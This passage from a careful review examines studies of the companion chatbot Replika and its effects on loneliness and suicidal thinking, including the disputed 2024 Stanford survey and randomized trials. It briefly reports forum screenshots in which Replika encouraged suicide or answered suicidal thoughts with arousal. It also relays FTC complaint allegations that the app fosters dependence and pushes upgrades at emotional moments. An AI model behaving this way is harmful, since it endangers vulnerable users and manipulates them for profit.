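# Studies of Replika's effects on loneliness, mental health and suicidal ideation

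## What is Replika, and what do its users say it does for them?

Replika is a companion chatbot, a conversational program meant to act as a friend, partner or confidant rather than to complete tasks. The company Luka makes the app, which Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist, launched in 2017. She had started coding a chatbot out of grief for her best friend, who died in a car accident in 2015. The company counts more than 30 million users, according to Rödder's interview with Kuyda, *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, which does not separate regular users from people who opened the app once. Kuyda said in the interview that one can think of Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one."

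Psychologists and marketing scholars have studied whether such a program helps lonely people or can harm them since about 2019. The largest claim for Replika's benefits comes from a Stanford survey by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, in which 30 of 1,006 student users credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide. Much of the other research consists of users' own descriptions of the app, which are mostly about more ordinary things.

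### How the app works

*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (Ma, Mei and Su, 2023) describes Replika as it was in early 2023. New users created a character, choosing its name, pronouns and appearance, and then sent it text or voice messages. They could talk freely with the character or follow scripted coaching programs, for example on improving social skills. Talking earned experience points, which raised the character's level and unlocked new personality traits, new topics and a journal written in the character's voice.

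Basic conversation is free. The paid Pro subscription let users earn points faster, have more scripted conversations and choose a relationship status, such as mentor, sibling or romantic partner, which changes how the character talks. Rödder said to Kuyda that sexual content is available only to paying users. Users state their age when they sign up but don't have to prove it. Kuyda said that most users are over 30 and that only a small number use Replika for romance. Rödder doubted that the number is small, because users often discuss intimate relationships on Reddit.

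Replika has changed several times, so each study's findings apply to the version its participants used. The earliest user studies date from 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the large language model on which Replika later ran. In late 2021, according to Maples and colleagues, the app combined a generative model with scripts written by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who typed certain words about suicide or abuse to crisis lines. In 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, noted in an article about one set of interviews that Replika had changed since the researcher finished them.

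### How researchers measure loneliness, and what users' reports can show

Loneliness in this research means distress at having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, so a person with many acquaintances can be lonelier than someone with two friends. *The Relationship Between Loneliness and Psychological Adjustment* lists the UCLA Loneliness Scale as one of the two most used questionnaires. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* describes its third version, which has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", that respondents answer from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores on the nine questions where a high number means less loneliness, then add up all the scores. A three-question version yields scores from 3 to 9.

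The other is the De Jong Gierveld scale, which the Stanford survey used. The full version has 11 items and the short form has six. *An Awareness, Courage, and Love Online Group Intervention for Chinese Older Adults* prints the short form, which includes "I experience a general sense of emptiness" and a positively worded statement about having enough people one feels close to. Each answer that indicates loneliness, even "more or less," counts as one point, so the short form's total ranges from 0 to 6.

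The Stanford survey separately measured perceived social support, or how far a person believes that others would help, using the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List (ISEL). Carnegie Mellon University's *Interpersonal Support Evaluation List* page describes 40 statements, half favorable and half unfavorable. A typical one in the Carnegie Mellon questionnaire is "There are several people that I trust to help solve my problems." Respondents rate each statement from definitely false to definitely true. A user who relies heavily on Replika has to decide whether to count it among the "people."

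Most of the studies below did not use these scales. Instead, researchers asked users what Replika had done for them. These self-reports are good evidence of how people feel about the app, but weaker evidence of what it caused. People misremember how they felt before, and someone who is fond of a chatbot that others mock has a reason to speak well of it.

Selection bias adds to the difficulty. It arises when the people in a study differ systematically from the people the conclusion is about. A researcher who recruits from a forum of Replika enthusiasts will find few people who deleted the app after a week, and a larger sample from the same forum would not correct this.

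None of the user studies from 2019 to 2023 had a control group of similar people who did not use Replika, so they also cannot show how much of any improvement would have happened anyway. A woman who downloads Replika in the month after a divorce and feels better half a year later may credit the app, but many people feel better half a year after a divorce. The safest way to get a control group is a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to use the app or not, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck.

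### What users described, 2019 to 2022

Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, downloaded 4,434 reviews of Replika from the Google Play store and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some kind of social support. They also surveyed 66 users in spring 2019, recruiting them through sites such as Facebook and Reddit without paying them. These users were 33 years old on average, and most were single, white and American. The team sorted the answers using an existing scheme of support types, and one answer could count under several types.

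| What people mentioned | Meaning | App reviews (1,854) | Survey (66 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Company, a sense of belonging | 77.1% | 65.2% |
| Emotional support | Care, and a place to talk without judgment | 44.6% | 48.5% |
| Appraisal support | Help in reflecting on oneself and one's abilities | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Informational support | Advice | 15.6% | 9.1% |
| Negative experiences | "Creepy" or nonsensical messages | 5.4% | – |
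| No impact, or unsure | – | – | 34.8% |

The 5.4% in the reviews column is the complaint rate only among reviews that also mentioned support, because the team had first set aside the rest. The rate among all 4,434 reviews could be much higher. The survey also favored positive answers, since one of the two questions analyzed asked what people liked about Replika. The other asked whether it had affected them in any way. Ta and colleagues acknowledged that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. The last row is therefore the most informative. About a third of respondents could not name an effect on their lives, even though they had volunteered without pay and most presumably liked the app.

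Three years later, some of the same researchers returned to the same 66 people's answers to examine why they had first tried Replika (Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*). Of the 59 who gave usable replies, 27 (46%) mentioned curiosity or boredom, 19 (32%) mentioned an interest in artificial intelligence, 14 (24%) mentioned loneliness, and five mentioned mental health problems such as panic attacks or depression. One person wanted to "vent to something that won't judge me." Nobody had come for information or advice.

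Nearly half of the 66 respondents described emotional support from Replika, which is a little surprising because the earlier paper found that almost none had gone looking for it. Perhaps people found an unexpected use for the app, or perhaps asking what they like about it draws warmer answers than asking why they signed up. We can't tell which from the two papers, since the respondents answered only once. Their conversations were mostly not therapy: 25 of the 59 talked about hobbies, games, music and similar topics, 12 about their emotions, and 10 about sex or intimacy.

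For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), a Norwegian group, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, conducted in-depth interviews with 18 users who had already formed a friendship with Replika. Their accounts largely fitted social penetration theory, which holds that human relationships grow closer as people reveal more about themselves. Contact began out of curiosity and stayed superficial, then deepened as users came to trust the chatbot and confided in it. Later, they often talked to it less, but the conversations still mattered to them. The users found the chatbot accepting and said it was good for their well-being. They were divided on how it affected the rest of their social lives, and they reported a sense of stigma.

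Everyone in that study had formed a friendship with Replika, so it could not show how often one fails to form. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022) then interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*. A companion paper, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), has 28 participants, who filled in questionnaires every two weeks. According to Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), the two groups overlap, and both had recently started using Replika.

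Some of the beginners the researchers followed grew attached to Replika, helped by the range of things they could do with it and by the chance to reflect on themselves. For others, technical faults and unpredictable behavior hindered the relationship or ended it. In the questionnaires, the researchers also found that talk about daily activities, or play and fantasy, could feel intimate to the user, and that the range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured. But this study also had no comparison group, and it examined how relationships form. Its interviews were not meant to measure whether participants were more or less lonely at week 12 than at week 1.

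### Users beside non-users, 2023

For *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), the Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users, recruited through the Replika forum on Reddit, and 135 non-users in the United States and Britain. They ran the survey in January and February 2023 and paid each participant $4. Users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected their social interactions, their relationships with family and friends, and their self-esteem, on a scale from 1 (very harmful) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very helpful). Their average ratings were 5.16, 4.84 and 5.57, respectively. Non-users read a description of the app and imagined having such a relationship, and their average ratings were 3.86, 3.80 and 4.15.

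According to the paper's summary, users judged these relationships beneficial and non-users judged them harmful. The first claim is accurate for these 82 users, although their most common answer about social interactions and about family and friends was "neutral." The second is overstated, since the non-users' averages were close to neutral and their average for self-esteem was slightly above it. More importantly, the non-users are not a control group. They were guessing about an experience they had never had, and comparing their guesses with users' memories does not measure the chatbot's effects. The study did not measure whether users were less lonely than non-users.

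Guingrich and Graziano also examined anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more social benefit (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, among non-users, whom no chatbot had helped. The simpler reading is that people who are well disposed toward humanlike machines rate everything about them more kindly, rather than that a humanlike chatbot works better.

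In open-ended answers, 82% of the users wrote only positive things. One believed that time spent caring for a Replika had "probably prevented me from committing suicide twice." But when asked whether it would be good or bad to depend on the chatbot a lot, users averaged 3.91, slightly on the bad side of neutral. The two authors listed the study's limitations as self-report, a self-selected sample and data from a single point in time. They have since run a randomized trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

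*One is the loneliest number… Two can be as bad as one* (Marriott and Pitardi, 2023) is mainly about dependence. Marriott and Pitardi, who are marketing scholars, read 321 posts on the Replika forum from late 2022 and interviewed 21 users. Users said the chatbot made them feel less alone, was always available and did not judge them, and some said these same qualities made it hard to stop using. Marriott and Pitardi then surveyed 572 American users of "AI friendship apps," of whom 220 (38.5%) mainly used Replika. The rest used other programs, including Woebot and Wysa, which deliver a form of therapy.

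They fitted a statistical model to see which traits of users and apps were associated with addiction and with the well-being users felt they gained from chatting. They measured addiction with items such as "Not chatting to my AI friend is something I worry about." Only the strength of the relationship with the chatbot predicted well-being (a standardized weight of 0.72, where 0 means no link). Loneliness did not predict well-being but weakly predicted addiction; the paper prints the weight as 0.108 in one place and 0.181 in another. Users who felt they gained more well-being also scored somewhat higher on addiction (0.19).

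Fear of judgment was by far the strongest predictor of addiction (0.46). Interviewees had said that they confided in a chatbot because friends might judge them, but the survey's sample item, "I worry about how my AI friend evaluates me," concerns judgment by the chatbot, which is a different and odder fear. Marriott and Pitardi concluded that the apps' negative effects on well-being "may be much greater" than the intended benefits, but their model does not compare the two. Because participants answered only once, it also cannot show whether loneliness leads to dependence or the reverse. The results do make it plausible that the same users experience both benefit and dependence.

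### Where the accounts agree, and who is missing

Across different years and versions of the app, users have said they like Replika because it is available at any hour and does not judge them. Ma and colleagues found both reasons in their analysis of 120 posts and 2,917 comments from the Replika forum, where some users also said that practicing with the chatbot had made them more confident with people. In both the American survey and the Norwegian interviews, users usually first tried Replika out of curiosity.

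The papers that agree are less independent than their number suggests. The two American papers use the same sample, and the two Norwegian follow-ups share most of theirs. Guingrich and Graziano recruited their users from the Replika forum on Reddit, Marriott and Pitardi studied posts from it, and Ma and colleagues took all their material from it. Men were more than half of the respondents in all three of the larger questionnaires outside Stanford, and 70% in Guingrich and Graziano's. Most survey participants lived in the United States or Britain. Minors are almost absent, although Ma and colleagues found a forum post whose writer claimed to be 14.

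The biggest gap in the research is people who tried Replika and left. A few of them appear in app-store reviews, and the 12-week interviews included some who were leaving at the time. Otherwise, researchers have sought out committed users. The Stanford survey admitted only students who had used the app for more than a month, and *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), with 204 survey responses and 30 interviews, set out to recruit heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT.

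## What did the 2024 Stanford survey find about suicidal thoughts, and how strong is the evidence?

The Stanford survey had 1,006 participants, more than any of the interviews or questionnaires described so far. Maples and colleagues emailed people picked at random from a list of Replika users, rather than recruiting from a forum of enthusiasts. Participants had to be students, be at least 18 and have used the app for more than a month. About three-quarters lived in the United States, and most earned less than $40,000 a year. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and participants received a $20 gift card for finishing it.

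Selecting people at random gives a representative sample only if most of them respond. Maples and colleagues give no response rate in the main text, so the 1,006 respondents could be most of the people they emailed or a small, unusually devoted fraction.

Participants completed the loneliness and social support questionnaires once. They also answered 13 open questions about their lives, their beliefs about Replika, their connection with it and the outcomes of using it. The researchers sorted these answers by hand, assigning labels, or codes, for what people mentioned. To check consistency, they scored another 35 participants and found agreement above 80% on each of the 21 codes they reported. That check is weak for rare answers. If 3% of participants mention suicide, a batch of 35 contains about one such person, and a coder could miss that person and still agree with a colleague on the other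 34.

There was no control group.

### What the students reported

Nearly two-thirds of participants (637, or 63.3%) described at least one of four benefits, and 25.1% described more than one.

| Benefit | What participants described | Share of the 1,006 |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | A friend who is always available, doesn't judge and is good to talk to | 49.8% |
| Therapy-like help | Working through emotions or problems | 18.1% |
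| Changes in their lives | Acting or thinking differently, such as handling stress better | 23.6% |
| Suicide prevention | Not attempting suicide because of Replika | 3.0% |
| None of these | – | 36.7% |

The scheme had no matching category for harm. Maples and colleagues described complaints briefly: one participant felt dependent on Replika, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five worried that paid upgrades could make mental health support inaccessible. The researchers saw no clear pattern of negative outcomes.

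But their figures on human relationships complicate that. Of the 976 participants who did not credit Replika with preventing a suicide attempt, 23% reported that it stimulated their contact with other people, 8% that it displaced such contact, and 69% neither. That 8% is about 78 people, more than twice the number who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt. They may not all have been worse off, but one of the two hypotheses the authors discuss is that chatbots make people lonelier by displacing human contact.

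On the loneliness scale, 90% of participants counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% perceived medium to high social support. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether loneliness drew these students to Replika.

Maples and colleagues compared the 90% with a figure of 53% for American students and concluded that Replika users were lonelier than students in general. The 53% comes from the American College Health Association's spring 2022 survey of undergraduates, which used the three-question UCLA scale. The Stanford survey used the De Jong Gierveld scale, so some of the 37-point gap may come from the different questionnaires. Replika users may well be lonelier than their classmates, but these two figures can't show by how much. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) still cites the comparison as a sign that AI companions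 may be a lifeline for students in acute distress.

### What the 3% means

The thirty participants (3%) who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt did so without being asked. One of them believed that it had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life." The lack of a question is in one respect a strength, because the survey didn't lead participants to this answer. It also means that 3% could understate how many would have credited Replika if asked.

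Maples and colleagues describe no question about suicidal thoughts, so it is impossible to calculate how often Replika helps suicidal users without knowing how many of the 1,006 participants had been suicidal while using it. The thirty would be half of the suicidal participants if there were 60, but a tenth if there were 300. Maples and colleagues also describe no question about whether such thoughts had become worse.

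Only seven of the thirty participants who say they came close to suicide "identified feelings of depression." That count seems to rest on what people chose to mention, since the article names no depression questionnaire. If so, other participants may well have had suicidal thoughts, or seen them worsen, without writing about it.

The survey probably missed many of the people with the worst experiences. Those who had given up Replika had little reason to spend an hour answering questions about it, and the survey could include users who believed Replika had saved them but not users who had died by suicide.

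The authors also describe the result in two different ways. In the abstract, they write that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation," meaning thoughts or plans of suicide. In the results, they write that it stopped people from attempting suicide. These are different claims, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Someone could credit a chatbot with preventing an attempt one night and still have suicidal thoughts for months, while someone whose thoughts faded after a conversation may never have been close to an attempt. The thirty users could report what they felt, but they could not know what they would have done without the app.

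Even if Replika did help, the survey does not show which part of it made the difference. A student who called a crisis line it referred them to and one who only talked to the app could both have written that Replika saved them. The authors suggest that its adaptable language model and lack of judgment were important, but its therapeutic scripts or crisis line referrals may have mattered more.

The Luddite's *Nature's Folly* (2024), a post on a technology blog, suggests that some participants may have been joking at the researchers' expense, though its author admits to not knowing this. There is no evidence that they were, and the thirty mentioned depression almost four times as often as the other participants, which fits sincere answers better than pranks. The missing comparison is a much more serious problem.

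### How the thirty differed from the other participants

Maples and colleagues looked for traits that set the thirty apart, hoping to learn how Replika might have helped. Among other things, they compared the link between loneliness and perceived social support in the two groups. Among the thirty, those with more support were generally less lonely, and the researchers described the correlation of −0.60 as strong. They described the correlation of −0.34 among the other 976 as less pronounced.

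The paper does not report a test of whether the two correlations differ, but the published numbers are enough to run one. The usual method first applies Fisher's transformation, which converts each correlation *r* to half the natural logarithm of (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). Ignoring the minus signs, 0.60 becomes 0.693 and 0.34 becomes 0.354, a difference of 0.339. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, is the square root of 1/(30 − 3) + 1/(976 − 3), or 0.195. Dividing 0.339 by 0.195 gives *z* = 1.74. If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (*p* = 0.08), which is above the 5% threshold the paper uses for its own tests.

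Thirty people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The true value for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.79 to −0.31, a range that includes the other participants' −0.34. Even a clear difference between the groups would be weak evidence about Replika's effects, since people who feel supported are generally less lonely whether or not they use a chatbot.

There is a smaller problem with another reported difference. The thirty more often saw Replika as an intelligence worthy of respect, and the paper gives a *p*-value of 0.013 for this, from a *t* statistic of 2.22. That *p*-value is for a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in one direction, although the authors say in the methods section that their tests were two-tailed. The two-tailed value is 0.027, which is still below 0.05, but the authors compared the groups on many traits and mention no correction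 for doing so. With 21 codes and no real differences, one would expect about one result below 0.05 by chance.

The depression result is stronger, with 7 of the thirty (23%) reporting depression, compared with 59 of the other 976 (6%). Fourteen of the thirty also described therapy-like help, a much higher rate than among the others. It makes sense that people who had been suicidal would report more depression and more conversations about their problems. Neither finding shows that those conversations prevented an attempt.

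Some of the differences may reflect how much people wrote. Longer answers give the coders more to find, and someone with a story about surviving a crisis probably writes more. Half of the thirty reported some effect on their human relationships, compared with 31% of the others. The thirty reported more stimulation (37% against 23%), which the authors emphasize, but also more displacement (13% against 8%). In both groups, stimulation was almost three times as common as displacement.

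In the discussion, Maples and colleagues propose experiments to test whether Replika made the thirty feel more socially supported. But in their survey, the thirty perceived about as much support as the other participants.

### The published dispute

Alejandro Ruiz, who wrote the *Nature's Folly* post, and the researcher Julia Zimmerman urged the journal to retract the survey. The journal instead asked them for a formal response, according to a later update on The Luddite. Their response appeared in November 2025 with a reply from the Stanford team. *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, an announcement from SOCKS, Zimmerman's research group at the University of Vermont, summarizes their main objection, which is that the survey lacks context about how Luka has marketed Replika and how people use it. Ruiz reprinted the Stanford team's six-point reply in The Luddite's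 *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026).

The objection most relevant to the results is that the survey doesn't tell readers that romance was a paid feature of Replika. Maples and colleagues wrote that in late 2021 Replika "was not programmed to initiate therapeutic or intimate relationships." But the 2024 post on The Luddite documents that nearly a year earlier, Replika's official Twitter account had told users they could role-play sexually if they paid for a romantic relationship. Both statements can be true, since an app can offer romance without initiating it. Still, people who pay for an artificial partner may differ from students who want someone to talk to, and their answers may not carry over to other chatbots.

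The authors replied that their sample was balanced: 50% male, 37% female and 13% other. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the participants were mostly young men, although women make up almost 60% of American undergraduates. But the figures don't show what the participants used Replika for. The critics exaggerated in their blog post when they called erotic role-play the app's primary use. In the 2022 paper on users' motives, only a minority said they talked with Replika about sex or intimacy.

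On marketing, the team replied that it had deliberately studied data and peer-reviewed research, and that advertisements from after 2021 are not evidence of who was using the app in 2021. The team is right about the later advertisements, but the Twitter message came before the survey. Asking participants whether their Replika was a friend, a mentor or a partner would have settled much of this argument.

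Zimmerman and Ruiz also suspected that the authors had accepted the company's account of its own product. The authors replied that they had contacted Replika only for information about how the app handled mental health, which Stanford's ethics board required. That is hard to reconcile with the recruitment, because a list of app users presumably came from the company. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that a Reddit user posted an invitation from Replika itself to "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence." If that invitation was for this survey, Luka helped recruit the participants. Companies often help with research on their apps, and this does not imply that Luka influenced the findings, but readers should know about it, particularly if users thought the company might see their answers.

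The remaining objection is that the original article did not declare that Bethanie Maples, its first author, is also chief executive of Atypical AI, an education company. The authors replied that Maples founded the "educational assessment company" in 2023 and that it has no financial or intellectual property connection to the research. The Luddite cites a podcast biography according to which the company also offers personalized AI tutoring, which is closer to a chatbot for students than assessment is. The company did not exist when the students answered the survey in 2021, but it did when the article came out in January 2024. The article should therefore have disclosed her role, as the reply now does, but the omission gives no reason to think that the thirty answers are false.

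The original article also left out its funding. Three weeks after publication, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) acknowledged a seed grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in *Author Correction*. An outside check of the survey answers would help more than any further declaration. The authors offer their data on reasonable request, but Ruiz reports asking in February 2024 and receiving no answer.

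404 Media raised a different complaint, that the authors left out years of reports of Replika harming users. Its reporter found screenshots on the Replika forum in which the chatbot encouraged suicide or responded to suicidal thoughts with arousal. Users also said that the 2023 removal of erotic role-play had driven them into crisis. The screenshots are no better than the thirty testimonials for measuring how often something happens, but they do show that a conversation with Replika could make a suicidal person worse, which the survey never asked about. The 2023 events came too late to affect the survey's answers, but the authors could have mentioned them in their 2024 article.

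### How the company has used the survey

In the article, Maples and colleagues wrote that researchers must study the positive findings further before drawing conclusions about how well such chatbots work. But in a later interview quoted by The Luddite, Maples said her work had "proven that AI companions can halt suicidal ideation." A survey without a control group can't prove that. The Luddite's post concedes that the result would have been unobjectionable if the authors had only reported it and called for more research.

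An account that appeared to represent Replika announced the survey on Reddit as evidence that the app "can help people feel better and live happier lives," 404 Media reported. Kuyda promoted the findings, especially those about suicide, on podcasts, and announced a mental health coaching app called Tomo in the month the survey came out. One podcast host opened an episode with her by suggesting that suicides might fall by "something like 25% or more," according to The Luddite. No result in the survey supports that figure.

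In October 2025, Kuyda told Rödder that "a study we did with Harvard," published in *Nature*, shows that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Her description resembles the Stanford survey, which appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a separate journal from the same publisher. If she meant that survey, the claim about loneliness is also wrong, because the researchers measured loneliness only once and could not tell whether it fell.

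The name *Nature* has also misled people with no stake in the company. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* acknowledges that the data are old and self-reported, but defends the survey as the work of Stanford academics and good enough for *Nature*. It uses the thirty reports to argue against making chatbot companies more liable for suicides. But the survey lacked a comparison, and academic authorship and peer review can't make up for that.

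In May 2026, The Luddite showed that one of the screens new users see when they first open Replika credits Stanford University with finding "stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement." The survey found both. Maples and colleagues had written only that participants were more likely to report stimulation than displacement.

Three advocacy groups had already complained about Luka's advertising to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the complaint in January 2025. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that they accused the company of misrepresenting research, making unsubstantiated health claims and inventing testimonials. In the 66-page complaint, the groups describe Luka's use of the Stanford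 survey as "de-contextualized, cherry-picked, and without crucial disclaimers," as quoted by The Luddite.

Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) also alleges that Luka made the chatbots as humanlike as possible and that this leads users into emotional dependence. According to the complaint, the app sends blurred "romantic" images that open an upgrade offer when tapped, and it suggests paying at emotionally charged moments in a conversation. These are allegations in a request for an investigation. Replika did not respond to Chow, who noted that the FTC's new chair had largely argued for deregulation.

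## Do loneliness and mental health change when Replika users are compared with other people?

Unlike the Stanford survey and the earlier user studies, three studies have compared Replika users with other people over time, with differing results. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect on loneliness. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo found that severely lonely students in China became less lonely. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found that Replika users on Reddit came to write more about loneliness and suicide than similar people did.

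| Study | Replika users | Comparison | Duration | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-game trial | 78 adults assigned to use it | 77 adults assigned to word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Chinese student trial | Part of a group of 120 severely lonely students | Students offered ordinary psychological support | 5 months | Lower with Replika |
| Reddit study | 1,984 people who chose it | Matched users of other Reddit forums | 1 year before and after | More language about loneliness |

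### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games (the Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections). Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and on average they did their task 6.6 days a week. Twelve people dropped out of the Replika group and 16 dropped out of the word-game group. These losses are small and similar enough that they probably did not distort the comparison much.

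The word games took as much time as Replika and also involved typing on a phone or computer, so any difference between the groups would more likely come from the conversation itself than from a new daily routine.

The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness on the 20-question UCLA scale. They also found no significant difference in social health, measured with 18 questions about such things as friendships and belonging to a community, or in how participants thought the task had affected their relationships.

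Guingrich and Graziano did find a temporary difference in the "desire to socially connect." Participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). The Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7, against 1.46 for the word-game group, and the gap was about the same on day 14. By day 21 there was no significant difference. They describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions weren't limited to human company. Both averages are also low, since 2 on the scale means "a little."

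Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 (22%) had kept using the app, while 40 of the game players (62%) had kept playing. This is evidence against the idea that almost anyone who tries Replika becomes dependent on it. It is much weaker evidence about dependence among people who seek out a companion, because these participants had not chosen Replika, and the comparison games are ones that many people play daily.

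Two features of the trial may have made a benefit harder to find. The researchers did not select people for being lonely, so many participants may not have been very lonely to begin with. For security, they also asked the Replika group not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive or identifiable, though users in the earlier interviews valued Replika largely because they could confide in it.

### Did seeing Replika as human make a difference?

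Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result leaves out a pattern involving anthropomorphism. Participants who wanted more company on day 1 later attributed more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Those who attributed more human qualities to it also reported that it had affected their social lives more, for better or worse (0.52). The effects they reported were mostly positive, and the correlation between attributing human qualities to Replika and reporting a positive effect was 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21.

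The researchers then fitted a mediation model, a way of calculating how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They estimated that anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

This result is correlational even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the researchers randomized who used Replika but not who saw it as humanlike. People who saw it as humanlike may have been more enthusiastic about technology from the start, or they may have come to see it that way because they were enjoying it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more and less humanlike versions of the app.

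There are two other reasons for caution. Participants who anthropomorphized Replika more did not score differently on the social health questionnaire, so the pattern appears only in people's own judgments of the chatbot's effect. People who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported larger social effects from them (0.33), so some people may give higher ratings to everything, as in the researchers' 2023 survey.

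### How small an effect could the trial detect?

A nonsignificant result can mean that Replika has no effect or that the trial was too small to find one. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

The paper gives no power calculation for the comparison between the two groups, but the group sizes are enough for an approximate one. It is easiest to measure the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores typically differ. With 78 and 77 people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(1/78 + 1/77), or 0.161 standard deviations. To count as significant at the usual 5% threshold, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times as large as that, or 0.31. For the observed difference to pass this mark 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another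 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.161 = 0.45 standard deviations

An effect of that size would make the average Replika user less lonely than about two-thirds of the word-game players, which is a large effect to expect from 10 minutes a day with an app. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, whether it was a benefit or a harm, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Researchers would need roughly 390 people per group to reach 80% power. Adjusting for each person's day-1 loneliness could have made the comparison more sensitive, but the researchers compared the two groups' scores directly.

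Given the trial's results, a large effect on loneliness over three weeks is unlikely for people like its participants, but a small benefit or harm is still possible.

### Severely lonely students in China

In a trial published in *Disability and Rehabilitation: Assistive Technology*, Lu and Guo randomly assigned 120 college students with severe loneliness to two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika. These students regularly told it how they felt, had deep conversations with it about their experiences, completed psychological assessments it provided and used it for help with their studies.

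The other group was offered ordinary psychological support, including educational events, counseling rooms and online counseling. The researchers also encouraged these students' teachers to talk with them more and pay attention to their psychological needs.

Both groups were about equally lonely at the start. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was significantly less lonely than the comparison group. It also had less social anxiety, more confidence in social situations and more psychological resilience.

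This is the best evidence so far that Replika can reduce loneliness. Random assignment should have balanced out ordinary recovery over time between the groups, and the comparison group received real support.

Still, the result does not isolate the chatbot's effect. The Replika students had scheduled activities, while the others had services they may not have used. Regularly putting feelings into words might help even without a chatbot, and a group that wrote in a diary on the same schedule would have tested this. Hedrih also points out that students probably knew which group was experimental. Since they rated their own loneliness, some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

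Hedrih's article gives no effect sizes or dropout figures, so the result is hard to weigh. Dropout over five months could matter a great deal, because if students who found Replika useless stopped taking part, those who remained would look better than the group that started. A small trial can also exaggerate an effect. With 60 students in each group, a simple comparison would be significant only if the observed difference were above about 0.36 standard deviations. If the true effect were smaller than that, any significant result would overstate it.

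### Why the two trials may disagree

The trials may not contradict each other. If Replika reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations in everyone, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed it. The true effect may also have been larger in China, where the students were much lonelier, used the app for longer and were told to share their feelings with it, whereas Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to share sensitive information.

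*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) is often cited in this debate, but in their one-session and week-long experiments the researchers used chatbots they had built on OpenAI's models, not Replika. They also analyzed app reviews, and 19.5% of Replika's 14,440 reviews mentioned loneliness, a higher share than for any of the other five apps they examined.

In the week-long experiment, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness just before and just after. Their loneliness fell by an average of 0.20 standard deviations per conversation. It also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as fast among the 362 people who only answered the daily questions. The conversations seem to have brought relief at the time, with no sign that it built up from day to day. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers as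 saying AI companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness." Guingrich and Graziano asked people each week how often they felt lonely in general, so they could easily have missed relief that fades within hours.

Even short-term relief may depend on the chatbot or the setting. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatting with a program designed to be a supportive friend did not change students' loneliness.

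### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Yuan and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment, which estimates an effect by comparing users with similar non-users. They wrote that randomly assigning people to use companion chatbots is neither practical nor ethical, although both trials did so. The quasi-experiment let them study people who had chosen to use Replika, and follow them for much longer than the trials did.

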